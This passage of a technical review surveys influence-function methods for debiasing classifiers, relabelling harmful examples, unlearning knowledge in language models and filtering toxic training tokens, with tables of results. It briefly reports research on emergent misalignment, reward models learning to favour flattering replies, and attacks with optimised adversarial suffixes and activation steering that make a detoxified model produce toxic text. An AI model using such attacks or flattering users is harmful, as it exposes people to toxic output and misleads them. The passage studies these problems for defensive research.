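| Non-linear classifier | Ordinary training | 0.326 | 59.3% | 0.261 | 59.3% |
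| Non-linear classifier | Fairness penalty | 0.144 | 59.1% | 0.054 | 58.2% |
| Non-linear classifier | Fair-IJ | 0.126 | 59.8% | 0.008 | 58.6% |
| Ten trigger tokens | Ordinary training | 0.348 | 58.3% | 0.234 | 58.3% |
| Ten trigger tokens | Fair-IJ | 0.110 | 57.2% | 0.089 | 56.6% |

Fair-IJ removed most of the gaps and lost less than two points of balanced accuracy. But all these classifiers are weak, and closing a gap at 58% balanced accuracy is much less of an achievement than closing it at 90%, because a classifier that gives every comment the same label has no gap and a balanced accuracy of 50%. The test also included only one strength of the fairness penalty, and a stronger penalty might have narrowed the gaps further.

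### Fast Model Debias

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning*, measure bias with counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ only in the attribute suspected of causing bias. They recolour the image for coloured digits, and switch the person's recorded gender or race for the Adult data. The bias is the absolute difference between the model's predictions for the two inputs, averaged over all pairs, so it is zero if the attribute has no effect.

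The method takes this bias as the target function and uses influence scores to rank the training examples by how much they contribute to it. In a test with coloured 3s and 8s, the most harmful examples had the usual colour for their digit, and the most helpful had an unusual one.

Chen and colleagues then compare three updates. The first removes the most harmful examples. The second replaces each of them with a bias-conflicting counterpart, using the relabelling formula. The third does the same with counterfactual pairs from outside the training set:

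θ_new = θ₀ + Σ H⁻¹ [∇L(c, θ₀) − ∇L(c̄, θ₀)]

where c is an ordinary example and c̄ is its counterfactual. In one comparison, the three updates raised accuracy from 65.2% to 90.7%, 91.2% and 90.4%. The first two took 37 and 40 seconds, and the third took 0.06 seconds.

Chen and colleagues adopt the third update as their method. It resembles a single, curvature-adjusted training step on data in which the attribute no longer predicts the label. It doesn't use the ranking of training examples, and it cannot undo the effect of the outside examples, because the model never trained on them. Its success is therefore evidence for using counterfactual data and second-order updates, but not for using influence scores to select examples.

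In the main experiments, only the final classifier layer changed. The table compares the method with several that retrain the model. The accuracy reported for CelebA is worst-group accuracy.

| Task | Method | Accuracy | Bias | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, usual colour in 99% of training images | Ordinary training | 51.3% | 0.493 | – |
| | Rebias | 80.4% | 0.230 | 1,658 s |
| | Fast Model Debias | 80.0% | 0.204 | 48 s |
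| Adult, gender | Ordinary training | 85.4% | 0.0195 | – |
| | SenSeI | 83.9% | 0.0016 | 692 s |
| | Li and Liu's reweighting | 82.6% | 0.0051 | 36 s |
| | Fast Model Debias | 81.9% | 0.0005 | 2.5 s |
| CelebA, blond hair | Ordinary training | 47.4% | 0.421 | – |
| | Distributionally robust optimisation | 84.4% | 0.321 | 28,860 s |
| | Fast Model Debias | 87.2% | 0.072 | 191 s |

On CelebA, the correction beat distributionally robust optimisation and was about 150 times faster. On Adult, it had the lowest bias. Chen and colleagues also claim the best accuracy there, but four of the seven other methods were more accurate for gender. These comparisons show how well the method debiases a model, but not whether the update reaches the parameters that retraining on altered data would give.

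The method also had information that ordinary training lacks, because Chen and colleagues took the ordinary examples for their pairs from the test set. For the coloured digits, they used 5,000 samples. A fairer test would also fine-tune the last layer on the same pairs for a few ordinary training steps.

The results on language models were mixed. Chen and colleagues edited BERT and GPT-2 using pairs of more and less stereotyped sentences, then measured how often the models preferred the stereotyped option, where 50% is ideal. For gender, the rate fell from 60.3% to 57.8% in BERT and from 62.7% to 60.4% in GPT-2. For race, the rate rose slightly in both models.

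Good counterfactuals can be hard to obtain. For CelebA, Chen and colleagues matched each photograph with a similar one of a person of the opposite gender, so the paired photographs also differ in other ways. In *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025) left the method out of their CelebA comparison because they could not easily construct counterfactuals. On images with a planted red patch, they masked the patch and fine-tuned the model, so their experiment is not an independent test of the one-step update.

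### Why developers edit the last layers

If every layer except the last is frozen, the last layer works like logistic regression on fixed features, and its loss is convex. With some weight decay, the loss has a single minimum, so retraining the layer from any starting point leads to the same parameters. This removes the warm-start gap that Bae and colleagues found in deep networks. If the layer hasn't reached its minimum, developers can finish training it with little compute. The main remaining error comes from linearisation, and a Newton step reduces it.

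The Hessian also becomes manageable. For a layer with 1,000 parameters, it has a million entries and a computer can invert it exactly, whereas for 21,000 parameters it has 441 million entries.

Chen and colleagues compared updates to one, two and three layers of their digit classifier.

| Layers updated | Parameters | Accuracy | Bias | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.3% | 0.493 | – |
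| Last | 1,000 | 71.2% | 0.276 | 4 s |
| Last two | 11,000 | 74.2% | 0.313 | 433 s |
| Last three | 21,000 | 61.5% | 0.295 | 496 s |

Accuracy was highest with two layers and fell sharply with three, while bias was lowest with one. The drop in accuracy is consistent with a less reliable estimate in a non-convex problem, but one small network is weak evidence. The set-up must also have differed from the main experiment, where accuracy started at the same level and rose to 80.0%.

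If the earlier layers are frozen, the influence estimate predicts the effect of removing examples from the last layer's training only, and the features still reflect those examples. This may be enough to correct the bias if the features represent the core and spurious attributes separately, because the last layer can then ignore the spurious one.

It fails if earlier layers have already mixed the two. In the marker task, let length be +1 for long sentences and −1 for short ones, and let the marker also be +1 or −1. Suppose the earlier layers pass on only one number, length plus twice the marker. Long sentences then give 3 or −1, and short ones give 1 or −3. No cut-off separates the two classes, and the best one is 75% accurate if all four combinations are equally common. Only a change to the earlier layers can recover the length rule.

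A last-layer edit also leaves the spurious attribute in the features, so a new classifier built on them could learn the same bias again.

### One-step updates on larger models

*Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a one-step correction on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model fine-tuned to recommend films and games. The method, FUDLR, first learns which examples to remove, balancing their influence on a fairness measure against the model's loss on them and the number removed. It then applies the update, including the factor 1/n, to the last layer of the added LoRA weights.

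On the film data, FUDLR took 1.3 hours, compared with 34.8 hours for the original fine-tuning. It only slightly increased the share of less popular films among the top five recommendations, from 32.6% to 32.8%. Retraining with new weights raised that share to 45.3% but reduced the hit rate (the share of cases in which the right film was among the top five) from 2.20% to 1.80%. FUDLR raised the hit rate from 2.20% to 2.26%, which is three more hits in 5,000 test cases.

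The changes for gender were similarly small. When the prompt didn't state the user's gender, the demographic parity gap for the top five recommendations went from 0.1551 to 0.1550. When the prompt stated it, the gap fell from 0.1554 to 0.1468, but the difference in hit rates for the top 20 rose from 0.0007 to 0.0050. Li, Zhang and colleagues report a negligible difference in performance between their edited model and a retrained one, but this only weakly supports the estimate, since a model that has barely changed may be close to the retrained one anyway.

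McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, ran a harder test, though on removing knowledge rather than bias. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had learned facts about invented authors. Their method, K-FADE, tries to remove the facts about some of these authors in one step. It uses a K-FAC approximation of the Gauss-Newton matrix, fitted only on the data to keep, and edits the feed-forward layers throughout the network.

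An experiment on a tenth of the authors compared the edited model's answers with those of a model retrained without the removed facts. A statistical test found no clear difference on those facts (p = 0.85). Simple gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the unwanted data without using curvature, produced answers that differed overwhelmingly from the retrained model's. On a smaller model, K-FAC also did much better than a diagonal approximation of the Hessian, so the quality of the curvature estimate mattered.

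But the edit damaged related knowledge. For the authors the model was supposed to remember, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones was 0.52, compared with 0.98 after retraining. Some answers about the removed authors also became gibberish, such as a name repeated over and over. A one-step correction of a bias could do similar damage, because models often learn both the bias and something useful from the same examples.

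McKinney and colleagues tried several step sizes, so their result supports the direction of the update more than its predicted size. They note that the theory holds for linear models but gives no guarantee for neural networks. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also warns that influence in a language model may reflect only a local linear approximation. *SIMU* (2025), which proposes a different unlearning method, names the computation needed for the inverse Hessian and the accuracy lost in approximating it as the main obstacles.

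Later training can also undo a correction. In a separate experiment, McKinney and colleagues suppressed hazardous knowledge with four steps on biology texts and four on cybersecurity texts. Fine-tuning on related biology texts for 200 steps then restored most of the biological knowledge. Adding the stored parameter change to the fine-tuned model suppressed some of that knowledge again, with no need to recalculate the update.

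## Finding and relabelling harmful examples without bias labels

Most of these corrections require labels for the spurious attribute, at least for a validation set or some counterfactual pairs, and often nobody has recorded them. A team that trains a classifier on 20,000 photographs of faces may not suspect that it uses gender to predict age. If only 0.5% of the photographs go against that pattern, someone would have to find about 100 of them. The team can use self-influence to look for these bias-conflicting examples without knowing what the bias is.

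### Why bias-conflicting examples look mislabelled

A model that classifies sentences by their marker treats a long sentence with the marker typical of short ones as a short sentence with the wrong label. The rest of the training data doesn't teach the model to answer "long" for that sentence, so removing it from the training set should sharply raise the model's loss on it. Self-influence estimates this increase, which is why Koh and Liang could use it to find flipped spam labels.

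Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, tested the same score on four biased image datasets. They ranked the training images by score, took as many from the top as there were bias-conflicting images, and measured precision, the share of selected images that were bias-conflicting. After ordinary training, precision was mostly below 25%.

They attribute the failure to a difference between mislabelled and bias-conflicting examples. A wrong label contradicts what the model has learned, whereas a bias-conflicting example still shows the core attribute. For example, a seagull photographed in a desert still looks like a seagull. Once the model has learned from other photographs what seagulls look like, it can recognise this one without training on it, so the photograph's self-influence falls.

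A linear version of the marker task shows how far the ranking can shift. Length and marker are each +1 or −1, the label is the length, and the marker is swapped on 10% of the sentences. The model predicts *a* × length + *b* × marker, and the loss is half the squared error. Suppose that early in training *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.8, the best fit using the marker alone, and that later *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1. The table gives the self-influence of four kinds of sentence, assuming that wrong labels are too rare to affect the fit.

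| Training sentence | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Usual marker, correct label | 0.04 | 0 |
| Swapped marker, correct label | 32.4 | 0.4 |
| Usual marker, wrong label | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Swapped marker, wrong label | 0.4 | 32.4 |

Early on, the correctly labelled bias-conflicting sentences stand out by a wide margin. Later, picking bias-conflicting examples from the top of the list would mostly yield labelling errors.

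### Bias-Conditioned Self-Influence

Jung and colleagues therefore compute self-influence on a model they have deliberately kept biased. They call the result Bias-Conditioned Self-Influence (BCSI), and it depends on two conditions.

One condition is to stop training early, after five epochs, because networks tend to learn the spurious attribute before the core one. In the experiments, accuracy rose quickly on images that fit the bias and slowly on the others, and the precision of self-influence declined as training continued.

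The other condition is a loss that favours easy examples, called generalised cross-entropy:

(1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability of the correct label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. The ordinary gradient is multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example at p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient, but one at p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. Examples that fit the bias are easier, so they dominate training.

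After five epochs, the model is far from a minimum, so BCSI is not a good estimate of the effect of leave-one-out retraining and serves only as a detector. To save computation, Jung and colleagues use only the last layer's gradients and Hessian.

The table compares the precision of the two scores. In the CIFAR-10 version, each class of photograph usually has its own type of corruption, such as fog or snow. NICO contains images of animals in settings that correlate with their species.

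| Dataset | Share of bias-conflicting images | Self-influence | BCSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.5% | 31.9% | 92.1% |
| Coloured digits | 2% | 39.4% | 82.9% |
| Coloured digits | 5% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 63.3% | 38.3% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20.2% | 50.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 20% | 41.1% | 69.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 50% | 58.7% | 71.8% |
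| NICO | Varies | 89.4% | 90.9% |

BCSI usually does better than plain self-influence, but on CIFAR-10 with the fewest bias-conflicting images, plain self-influence found far more of them. When half the images are bias-conflicting, random selection would have a precision of 50%. Jung and colleagues also seem to have trained for five epochs before computing either score. If so, this table shows only the effect of the loss function, not the benefit of stopping early.

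### The pivotal set and fine-tuning

The next step is to collect a small "pivotal set" that consists mainly of bias-conflicting examples. Jung and colleagues take the 100 highest-scoring images in each class, repeat this with three differently initialised models and keep only the images that appear in all three selections. On CIFAR-10 with 0.5% bias-conflicting images, a single model's selection contained 1,000 images, of which 13% were bias-conflicting. Keeping only the shared images removed roughly 40 bias-conflicting images and over 750 others, which left about 200 images, 46% of them bias-conflicting.

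They then fine-tune the biased model for 100 steps on

loss on the pivotal set + λ × loss on a random batch of the remaining data

with λ = 0.1. The second term keeps the model from forgetting the rest of the data. They update every layer, because they found that in heavily biased data the earlier layers had become biased too and retraining the last layer was not enough. This is the failure that threatens one-step edits of the last layer.

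The table shows test accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 when starting from either ordinary training or SelecMix, an earlier debiasing method that blends pairs of training images. The test data are unbiased. With ten classes and ten corruptions, a share of 90% means the training data are unbiased too.

| Bias-conflicting share | Share in pivotal set | Ordinary training | After fine-tuning | SelecMix | After fine-tuning |
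|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45.6% | 20.5% | 26.6% | 37.6% | 38.7% |
| 1% | 68.2% | 24.9% | 33.5% | 40.1% | 46.2% |
| 2% | 86.1% | 29.0% | 40.8% | 47.5% | 52.7% |
| 5% | 96.6% | 40.2% | 49.3% | 54.9% | 59.7% |
| 20% | 99.9% | 59.5% | 62.8% | 62.1% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 98.3% | 71.3% | 70.6% | 62.5% | 66.5% |
| 90% | – | 76.0% | 73.6% | 65.8% | 69.3% |

Starting from ordinary training, the gain is largest at 2%, where the pivotal set is already fairly pure and the model still has much to correct. When the data have little or no bias, fine-tuning on only 100 images per class slightly hurts performance. Using 2,000 per class removed this loss and gave 76.1% on the unbiased data, but a developer who doesn't know how biased the data are can't tell which size to choose. SelecMix is riskier in that situation because it loses ten points on unbiased data.

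Fine-tuning also helped models that other methods had already debiased. Across four starting methods and nine heavily biased datasets, accuracy rose in 35 of 36 cases. On Waterbirds, fine-tuning raised worst-group accuracy from 68.7% to 87.6% for a model with ordinary training and from 74.7% to 89.7% for one trained with SelecMix. D3M had reached a similar level using group labels for the validation set, although it started from a weaker model. On CivilComments, fine-tuning raised the worst-group accuracy of an already debiased text classifier from 63.7% to 78.5%, but average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 86.9%.

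The Hessian may not matter much here. With TracIn, which doesn't use the Hessian, the corrected SelecMix model reached 69.2% on the face dataset, versus 65.8% with the standard version, and also did slightly better on Waterbirds. Another approximation of the inverse Hessian, based on Arnoldi iteration, lowered Waterbirds accuracy to 71.1%, below that of the uncorrected SelecMix model.

### Relabelling harmful examples

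In *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*, Kong, Shen and Huang (2022) ask which training examples raise the loss on a small validation set with clean labels, and whether new labels could make those examples useful. Their method, RDIA, needs no record of the spurious attribute, but the validation set must resemble the data the model will be used on.

RDIA trains a model, computes each training example's influence on the total validation loss, and marks an example as harmful if its estimated harm exceeds a threshold α. It then changes the labels of the harmful examples and retrains. With two classes, each harmful example gets the other label.

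The case for relabelling rests on a short calculation. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the example's current label. Removing the example takes away its gradient, ∇L. Relabelling replaces the loss −log p with −log(1 − p), which changes the gradient by −∇L/(1 − p). To first order, therefore,

effect of relabelling = effect of removal / (1 − p)

If removing an example would lower the validation loss, relabelling it should lower the loss by more. The difference grows with p, the probability the model assigns to the example's current label. The predicted improvement from relabelling is about 11% larger than from removal at p = 0.1, twice as large at p = 0.5, and ten times as large at p = 0.9.

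With more than two classes, nobody knows which other label is right. RDIA sets the entry for the current class *m* to zero and gives every other class *k* the value

log(1 − pₘ) / ((K − 1) log pₖ)

where K is the number of classes. These values need not add up to 1. They are chosen so that the loss at the current model becomes −log(1 − pₘ), the loss for the statement "not class *m*". If the current class has a probability of 0.5 and two others have 0.4 and 0.1, their new values are 0.38 and 0.15.

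The proof assumes that each example's influence is independent and that the change is very small. Both assumptions are least safe when p is close to 1, which is also where the predicted gain is greatest. The proof also doesn't require the new label to be true. In the marker task, a long sentence with the usual marker could count as harmful on an unbiased validation set. Relabelling it "short" would weaken the marker rule, but it would also teach the model something false about length.

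Kong and colleagues first tested logistic regression on ten datasets without adding label errors. RDIA had the lowest or joint lowest test loss on nine, though often by very little. On a breast cancer dataset, the loss was 0.091 after ordinary training, 0.073 after removing the harmful examples and 0.065 after relabelling them. On the Adult income data, all three losses were 0.338.

The differences became much larger with randomly flipped labels. The table gives results for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with 11,684 training images and two values of α.

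| Labels flipped | Test loss, ordinary training | Relabelled at α = 0.002 | Test loss | Relabelled at α = 0.0002 | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.025 | 71 | 0.021 | 530 | 0.090 |
| 20% | 0.257 | 1,721 | 0.032 | 1,804 | 0.039 |
| 50% | 0.694 | 4,139 | 0.052 | 4,193 | 0.041 |
| 80% | 1.598 | 6,545 | 0.047 | 6,589 | 0.041 |

With clean labels, the lower threshold relabels 530 images and nearly quadruples the loss, so relabelling too readily is worse than doing nothing. In the 50% row, half of all labels in a two-class task are flipped at random, so the training labels carry no information about the true classes, and everything RDIA recovers about them must come from the validation set. Kong and colleagues used a large validation set, equal to 30% of the training data in the logistic regression experiments. They did not compare RDIA with a model trained only on the validation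 set, which would have been an informative baseline. *Resolving training biases via influence based data relabeling*, a short commentary from appliedAI, describes the gains as unsurprising given the use of validation data and suggests that the method's practical reach may be limited.

RDIA still reduced test loss with a smaller validation set, but by less. With 40% of labels flipped, the loss was 0.52 with ordinary training, 0.34 with RDIA using 100 validation images, and 0.08 with RDIA using 1,000.

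RDIA gave mixed results on deep networks. On ten-class CIFAR-10 with its original labels, it lowered the test loss of a convolutional network from 0.77 to 0.61, while removing harmful examples raised the loss slightly. With LeNet, a much weaker network for this task, RDIA raised the loss from 1.16 to 1.26. Finding the harmful images took seven to nine hours on CIFAR-10. When many labels were wrong, the influence estimates were too inaccurate to find most of them.

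For deep networks with noisy labels, Kong and colleagues propose a variant that doesn't use influence functions. It treats the examples with the highest loss in each batch as mislabelled and trains on them with the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the given label. With 40% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 77.3%. But bias-conflicting examples also have a high loss in a biased model, so this variant would push the model away from the correct labels of the examples most needed to correct the bias.

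### Detecting labelling bias

Random flips are a mild error because they partly cancel out. Labelling bias is systematic, as when annotators miss a disease more often in one group of patients. This bias also undermines the reweighting methods, because they measure true positive rates against the labels.

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, simulated labelling bias in a set of handwritten 4s and 9s by relabelling 20% of the 9s as 4s. They trained a small convolutional network on the altered data, then averaged each training image's influence on the test images the network misclassified. They kept only the diagonal entries of the Hessian, which ignores all interactions between parameters.

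At one threshold, the scores flagged almost 90% of the flipped images and only 0.40% of the others. With roughly 1,190 flipped images and 10,600 others, a reviewer would see about 1,070 real errors and 42 false alarms. But the set-up favoured detection, because Jørgensen and colleagues chose a network that was clearly sensitive to the flips, and the test labels were correct. If the test data had contained the same labelling bias, 9s that the model classified as 4s would often have counted as correct.

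Mislabelled examples were much harder to find in chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues relabelled 20% of the scans showing pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, as healthy. They used ResNet18, which has 11 million parameters, and computed the full Hessian for the last layer only. Scans with flipped labels still tended to have more harmful scores, but their scores overlapped with those of the other scans. For one misclassified scan, three of the ten most harmful training scans had flipped labels. Even if 20% of all the training scans had been flipped, picking ten at random would produce three or more about a third of the time, so this case is weak evidence that the scores identify flipped labels.

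They suspect that the last-layer Hessian contributed to the weaker result. The experiment can't confirm this, because the dataset and the network changed along with the approximation. Separating these causes would require comparing several approximations on the same network.

### Telling rare examples from wrong ones

A high self-influence score can mean that an example is rare, difficult or mislabelled, and each calls for a different response. A bias-conflicting example should count more, a mislabelled one should get a new label, and a blurred photograph may need no action. The most harmful X-rays in Jørgensen and colleagues' study included scans with odd patterns or artefacts. A third of the images in Jung and colleagues' pivotal set for faces fitted the bias.

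In *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (2022), Ahn and Yun added wrong labels to biased image datasets and showed how harmful it can be to confuse mislabelled examples with bias-conflicting ones. Three debiasing methods that give more weight to examples with a high loss or a wrong prediction did worse than ordinary training, because they amplified the wrong labels as well. Label-cleaning methods removed nearly all of about 5,000 mislabelled images, but they also removed most of the valuable bias-conflicting images.

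Even a few labelling errors can matter. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) reports a test on coloured digits in which 1% of the images had random labels. A method that gives extra weight to minority examples was most accurate at the start of training, before the weights took effect.

BCSI only partly protects against mislabelled images. A mislabelled image is likely to score highly in all three runs, so the intersection won't remove it, and fine-tuning would then reinforce its label. Jung and colleagues did not test datasets with both a bias and added label errors. In the linear example, the inverse Hessian does help early in training. A correctly labelled sentence with a swapped marker and a mislabelled one with the usual marker have the same loss and gradient norm. The inverse Hessian gives the correctly labelled sentence nine times the score because its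 combination of length and marker is rare. A diagonal Hessian or TracIn would give the two sentences equal scores.

RDIA distinguishes bias-conflicting examples from mislabelled ones by their effect on a clean, unbiased validation set, where only the bias-conflicting examples should improve performance. If the validation data share the bias, a model that relies on the spurious attribute does well on them, so bias-conflicting examples may look harmful.

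Ahn and Yun avoid the labels when searching for bias-conflicting examples. They train a biased model mainly on examples that fit the bias and have clean labels, then measure the entropy of its output on every image:

−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

A prediction's entropy is high when the model is unsure. If most training photographs of camels show a desert, the model will confidently recognise another camel in a desert, even if someone has labelled it "horse". It should be less sure about a bias-conflicting image, such as a camel in a forest. Ahn and Yun draw high-entropy images more often in the final training run, and only then apply a method for handling wrong labels. On coloured digits with 1% bias-conflicting images and 10% wrong labels, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 91.8%. The method could miss a bias-conflicting example if the spurious attribute is so clear that the biased model is confidently wrong.

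When no score can determine whether a flagged example is harmful, people can inspect it. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this for the preference data used to train language models. Annotators choose the better of two replies, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Annotators may favour a reply because it is long or flattering, and the reward model then learns to do the same.

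Min and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15,000 such choices after flipping some of them in favour of longer or more flattering replies. To find the flipped choices without labels marking them, they measured influence on a validation set aimed at the suspected bias, such as 2,629 comparisons in which the better reply was also concise. Influence scores identified the flipped choices more accurately than GPT-4o or outlier detection methods did.

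They then applied the scores to the original data and had people review 100 flagged choices. The reviewers judged 47 to be mislabelled. Relabelling all 100 automatically would have corrected those 47 and reversed 53 choices that the reviewers had not judged wrong.

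## Removing or suppressing influential data in language models

Min and colleagues' preference data still had right and wrong answers. A language model that writes insults or gives dangerous advice usually makes no error in that sense, because it learns to predict the next token, and an insult on a web page is as valid a target as the rest of the page. Researchers therefore build the target function from sample text, as Luo and colleagues did for abstention.

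Training documents also differ from photographs or loan records because a document of several thousand tokens may contain only one harmful sentence. A single score for the document combines that sentence's influence with that of the surrounding text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered pretraining data to remove medical knowledge, though without using influence functions. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering individual tokens damaged other abilities less than filtering whole documents.

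### Building a target from sample responses

The simplest behavioural target is the log-likelihood of one unwanted reply. But the likelihood of an insulting reply about football depends on training text about football as well as text containing insults. Averaging over many unwanted replies reduces the effect of any one subject, although the replies still share grammar and common words. Subtracting the average log-likelihood of acceptable replies removes much of what the two sets have in common, as the paired sentences did in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests.

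Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used graded replies instead of two separate sets. They studied emergent misalignment, so they took a model that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on bad advice and sampled ten replies to each test question. A second language model graded each reply from 0 (harmful) to 9 (well aligned). For one question, a target that rises with harmfulness is

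f(θ) = Σₖ (s̄ − sₖ) log P(cₖ | θ)

where cₖ is a reply, sₖ is its grade and s̄ is the average grade for that question. If three replies have grades of 8, 6 and 1, the average is 5 and their weights are −3, −1 and +4. The weights add up to zero, so a training example that makes all three replies more likely by the same factor, perhaps by teaching the model to write fluent English, has no effect on the target.

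### Why ordinary scores missed toxic text

In *IF-Guide*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first tried ordinary influence scores on toxic language. They trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text, then used EK-FAC to score every training example by its estimated influence on the average log-likelihood of toxic completions. They used Detoxify, an automatic classifier, to pick these completions out of RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of prompts and completions. They then removed the training examples with the highest scores and retrained the model.

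Removing up to 10% of the examples lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33%, but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 21%. Coalson and colleagues found that high-scoring documents often contained many common words and punctuation marks unrelated to toxicity. Toxic completions contain such words too, so any text that helps the model predict "the" can make a toxic completion more likely.

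Their method, IF-Guide, subtracts the average gradient for harmless completions and scores tokens instead of documents. Because a document's gradient is a sum over its tokens, each token can have its own score. For token *j* in document *i*, it is

Sᵢⱼ = −(g_toxic − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(xᵢⱼ, θ₀)

where g_toxic and g_safe are the average gradients of the log-likelihood for the two sets of completions, and L(xᵢⱼ, θ₀) is the loss on that token given the text before it. A positive score means that training on the token makes toxic completions more likely relative to harmless ones. The token scores add up to the document's score, so splitting the document only reveals which parts are responsible.

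Selecting the tokens with the highest scores still didn't work well in early tests. Coalson and colleagues therefore count the top 1% of tokens as influential and rank each document by both the number of these tokens and their total score, so a document with one stray high score ranks low. They then go down the ranking, selecting each influential token and its immediate neighbours, until they have selected 2% of the training data.

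### Training against the selected tokens

IF-Guide keeps the selected tokens in the data but reverses the sign of their loss. With T as the set of selected positions in a document and pⱼ as the probability of token *j*, the training loss is

−Σ log pⱼ (over j not in T) + λ Σ log pⱼ (over j in T)

Removing a token from the loss would give it a weight of zero, whereas this loss gives it a weight of −λ. Coalson and colleagues set λ = 1, so the weight moves from +1 to −1. The first-order influence estimate for this change is twice the estimate for removing the token.

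The penalty also stays strong as the selected tokens become less likely. For an ordinary token, the push on the model's output is proportional to 1 − pⱼ, where pⱼ is the token's probability, so it vanishes as the model becomes certain of the token. For a selected token, the same factor approaches 1 as the token becomes less likely. This may be why training became unstable when λ was greater than 1. Those models repeated tokens indefinitely, and their measured toxicity rose above that of the ordinary model.

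To measure toxicity, Coalson and colleagues generated 25 short completions for every prompt with each model. The table gives the share of prompts for which Detoxify rated at least one completion as toxic. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Reward-augmented decoding (RAD) leaves the model unchanged and uses a second model to steer it away from toxic words during generation.

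| Method | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.0% | 57.5% | 59.1% | 59.3% |
| Removing documents with banned words | 39.0% | 42.4% | 44.8% | 42.2% |
| Removing documents that Detoxify rates as toxic | 30.4% | 33.4% | 35.7% | 35.0% |
| DPO | 33.0% | 40.3% | 43.3% | 47.8% |
| RAD | 9.4% | 11.7% | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| IF-Guide | 5.4% | 8.5% | 6.5% | 8.5% |
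| *Perplexity, ordinary training* | 25.84 | 20.80 | 18.74 | 17.83 |
| *Perplexity, IF-Guide* | 26.77 | 21.88 | 22.22 | 23.01 |

IF-Guide had the lowest toxicity on all four models, but its lead over RAD came from toxic prompts. RAD did slightly better on harmless prompts, and better on two other benchmarks that consist mostly of them. The two methods work well together, and combining them reduced the share of toxic outputs on Pythia-1B to 2.0%.

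The loss of fluency grew with model size. Perplexity rose by 4% on the smallest model and 29% on Llama-3.2-1B, and Pythia-1B trained with IF-Guide predicted text worse than an ordinary model less than half its size. Coalson and colleagues think the cause is the small training set, which is about a twentieth of the recommended size for the larger models. A fine-tuning experiment gives this some support. They used the penalty to continue training the models, including public Pythia models of 2.8 and 12 billion parameters that had been trained on far more text. The toxic share fell by a factor of 3.9 to 10.8, and perplexity rose by at most 6.5%.

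Coalson and colleagues used Detoxify both to select the toxic completions for the target and to grade the results, which may favour IF-Guide. They repeated the grading with a classifier for implicit toxicity, such as stereotyping. By this measure, IF-Guide still did better than RAD, reducing the toxic share on Pythia-1B from 56% to 23%, while RAD reduced it to 28%. However, IF-Guide reduced toxicity by a factor of only 2.4, compared with 9 when Detoxify was the grader.

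### Selection, penalty and what the model retains

Coalson and colleagues also changed parts of the method separately on Pythia-410M.

| Tokens selected by | Treatment | Toxic share | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training | 57.5% | 20.80 |
| IF-Guide | Penalty | 8.5% | 21.88 |
| IF-Guide | Removal from the loss | 26.3% | 20.78 |
| Ordinary influence scores | Penalty | 43.4% | 21.04 |
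| Detoxify | Penalty | 21.1% | 88.43 |

Removing the influential data alone achieves a good part of the reduction in toxicity without raising perplexity, and it works better than removing the documents that Detoxify rates as toxic. Penalising the data lowers toxicity by about 1.6 times as much as removing it, but the data must be selected accurately. When Detoxify chose whole sequences to penalise, they contained so much harmless text that the model's predictions became very poor.

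The result also depends heavily on how many neighbouring tokens count as context. The toxic share was 43% with no neighbours, 9% with one on each side and 45% with two. Coalson and colleagues suspect that the wider window takes in too much harmless text. It also fills the 20-million-token limit with fewer influential tokens. A developer with different data would probably have to tune this setting again.

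IF-Guide aims to stop a model from learning toxic behaviour, but a model trained with it still learns something about toxicity. Coalson and colleagues took the difference between the average internal activations of an IF-Guide-trained Pythia-1B on toxic and harmless prompts. Adding this toxicity direction to the activations had no effect, but subtracting it made the model produce toxic text for every prompt. They conclude that training created a direction that suppresses toxicity, at least in part. When they attacked the IF-Guide version of Pythia-410M with random-looking suffixes optimised to provoke toxic replies, 22% of attempts succeeded, about half the rate for the ordinary and DPO models.

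Computing the scores is slow for large models. Scoring a billion tokens took 145 hours on one high-end chip with Llama-3.2-1B, and 7.5 hours with Pythia-160M, which was run with faster arithmetic. The tokens selected using the four models overlapped by only about 45% on average, yet a target model's toxicity changed by less than five percentage points when its tokens were selected using another model. Many different selections therefore seem to work about equally well for reducing toxic language.

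### Concept Influence

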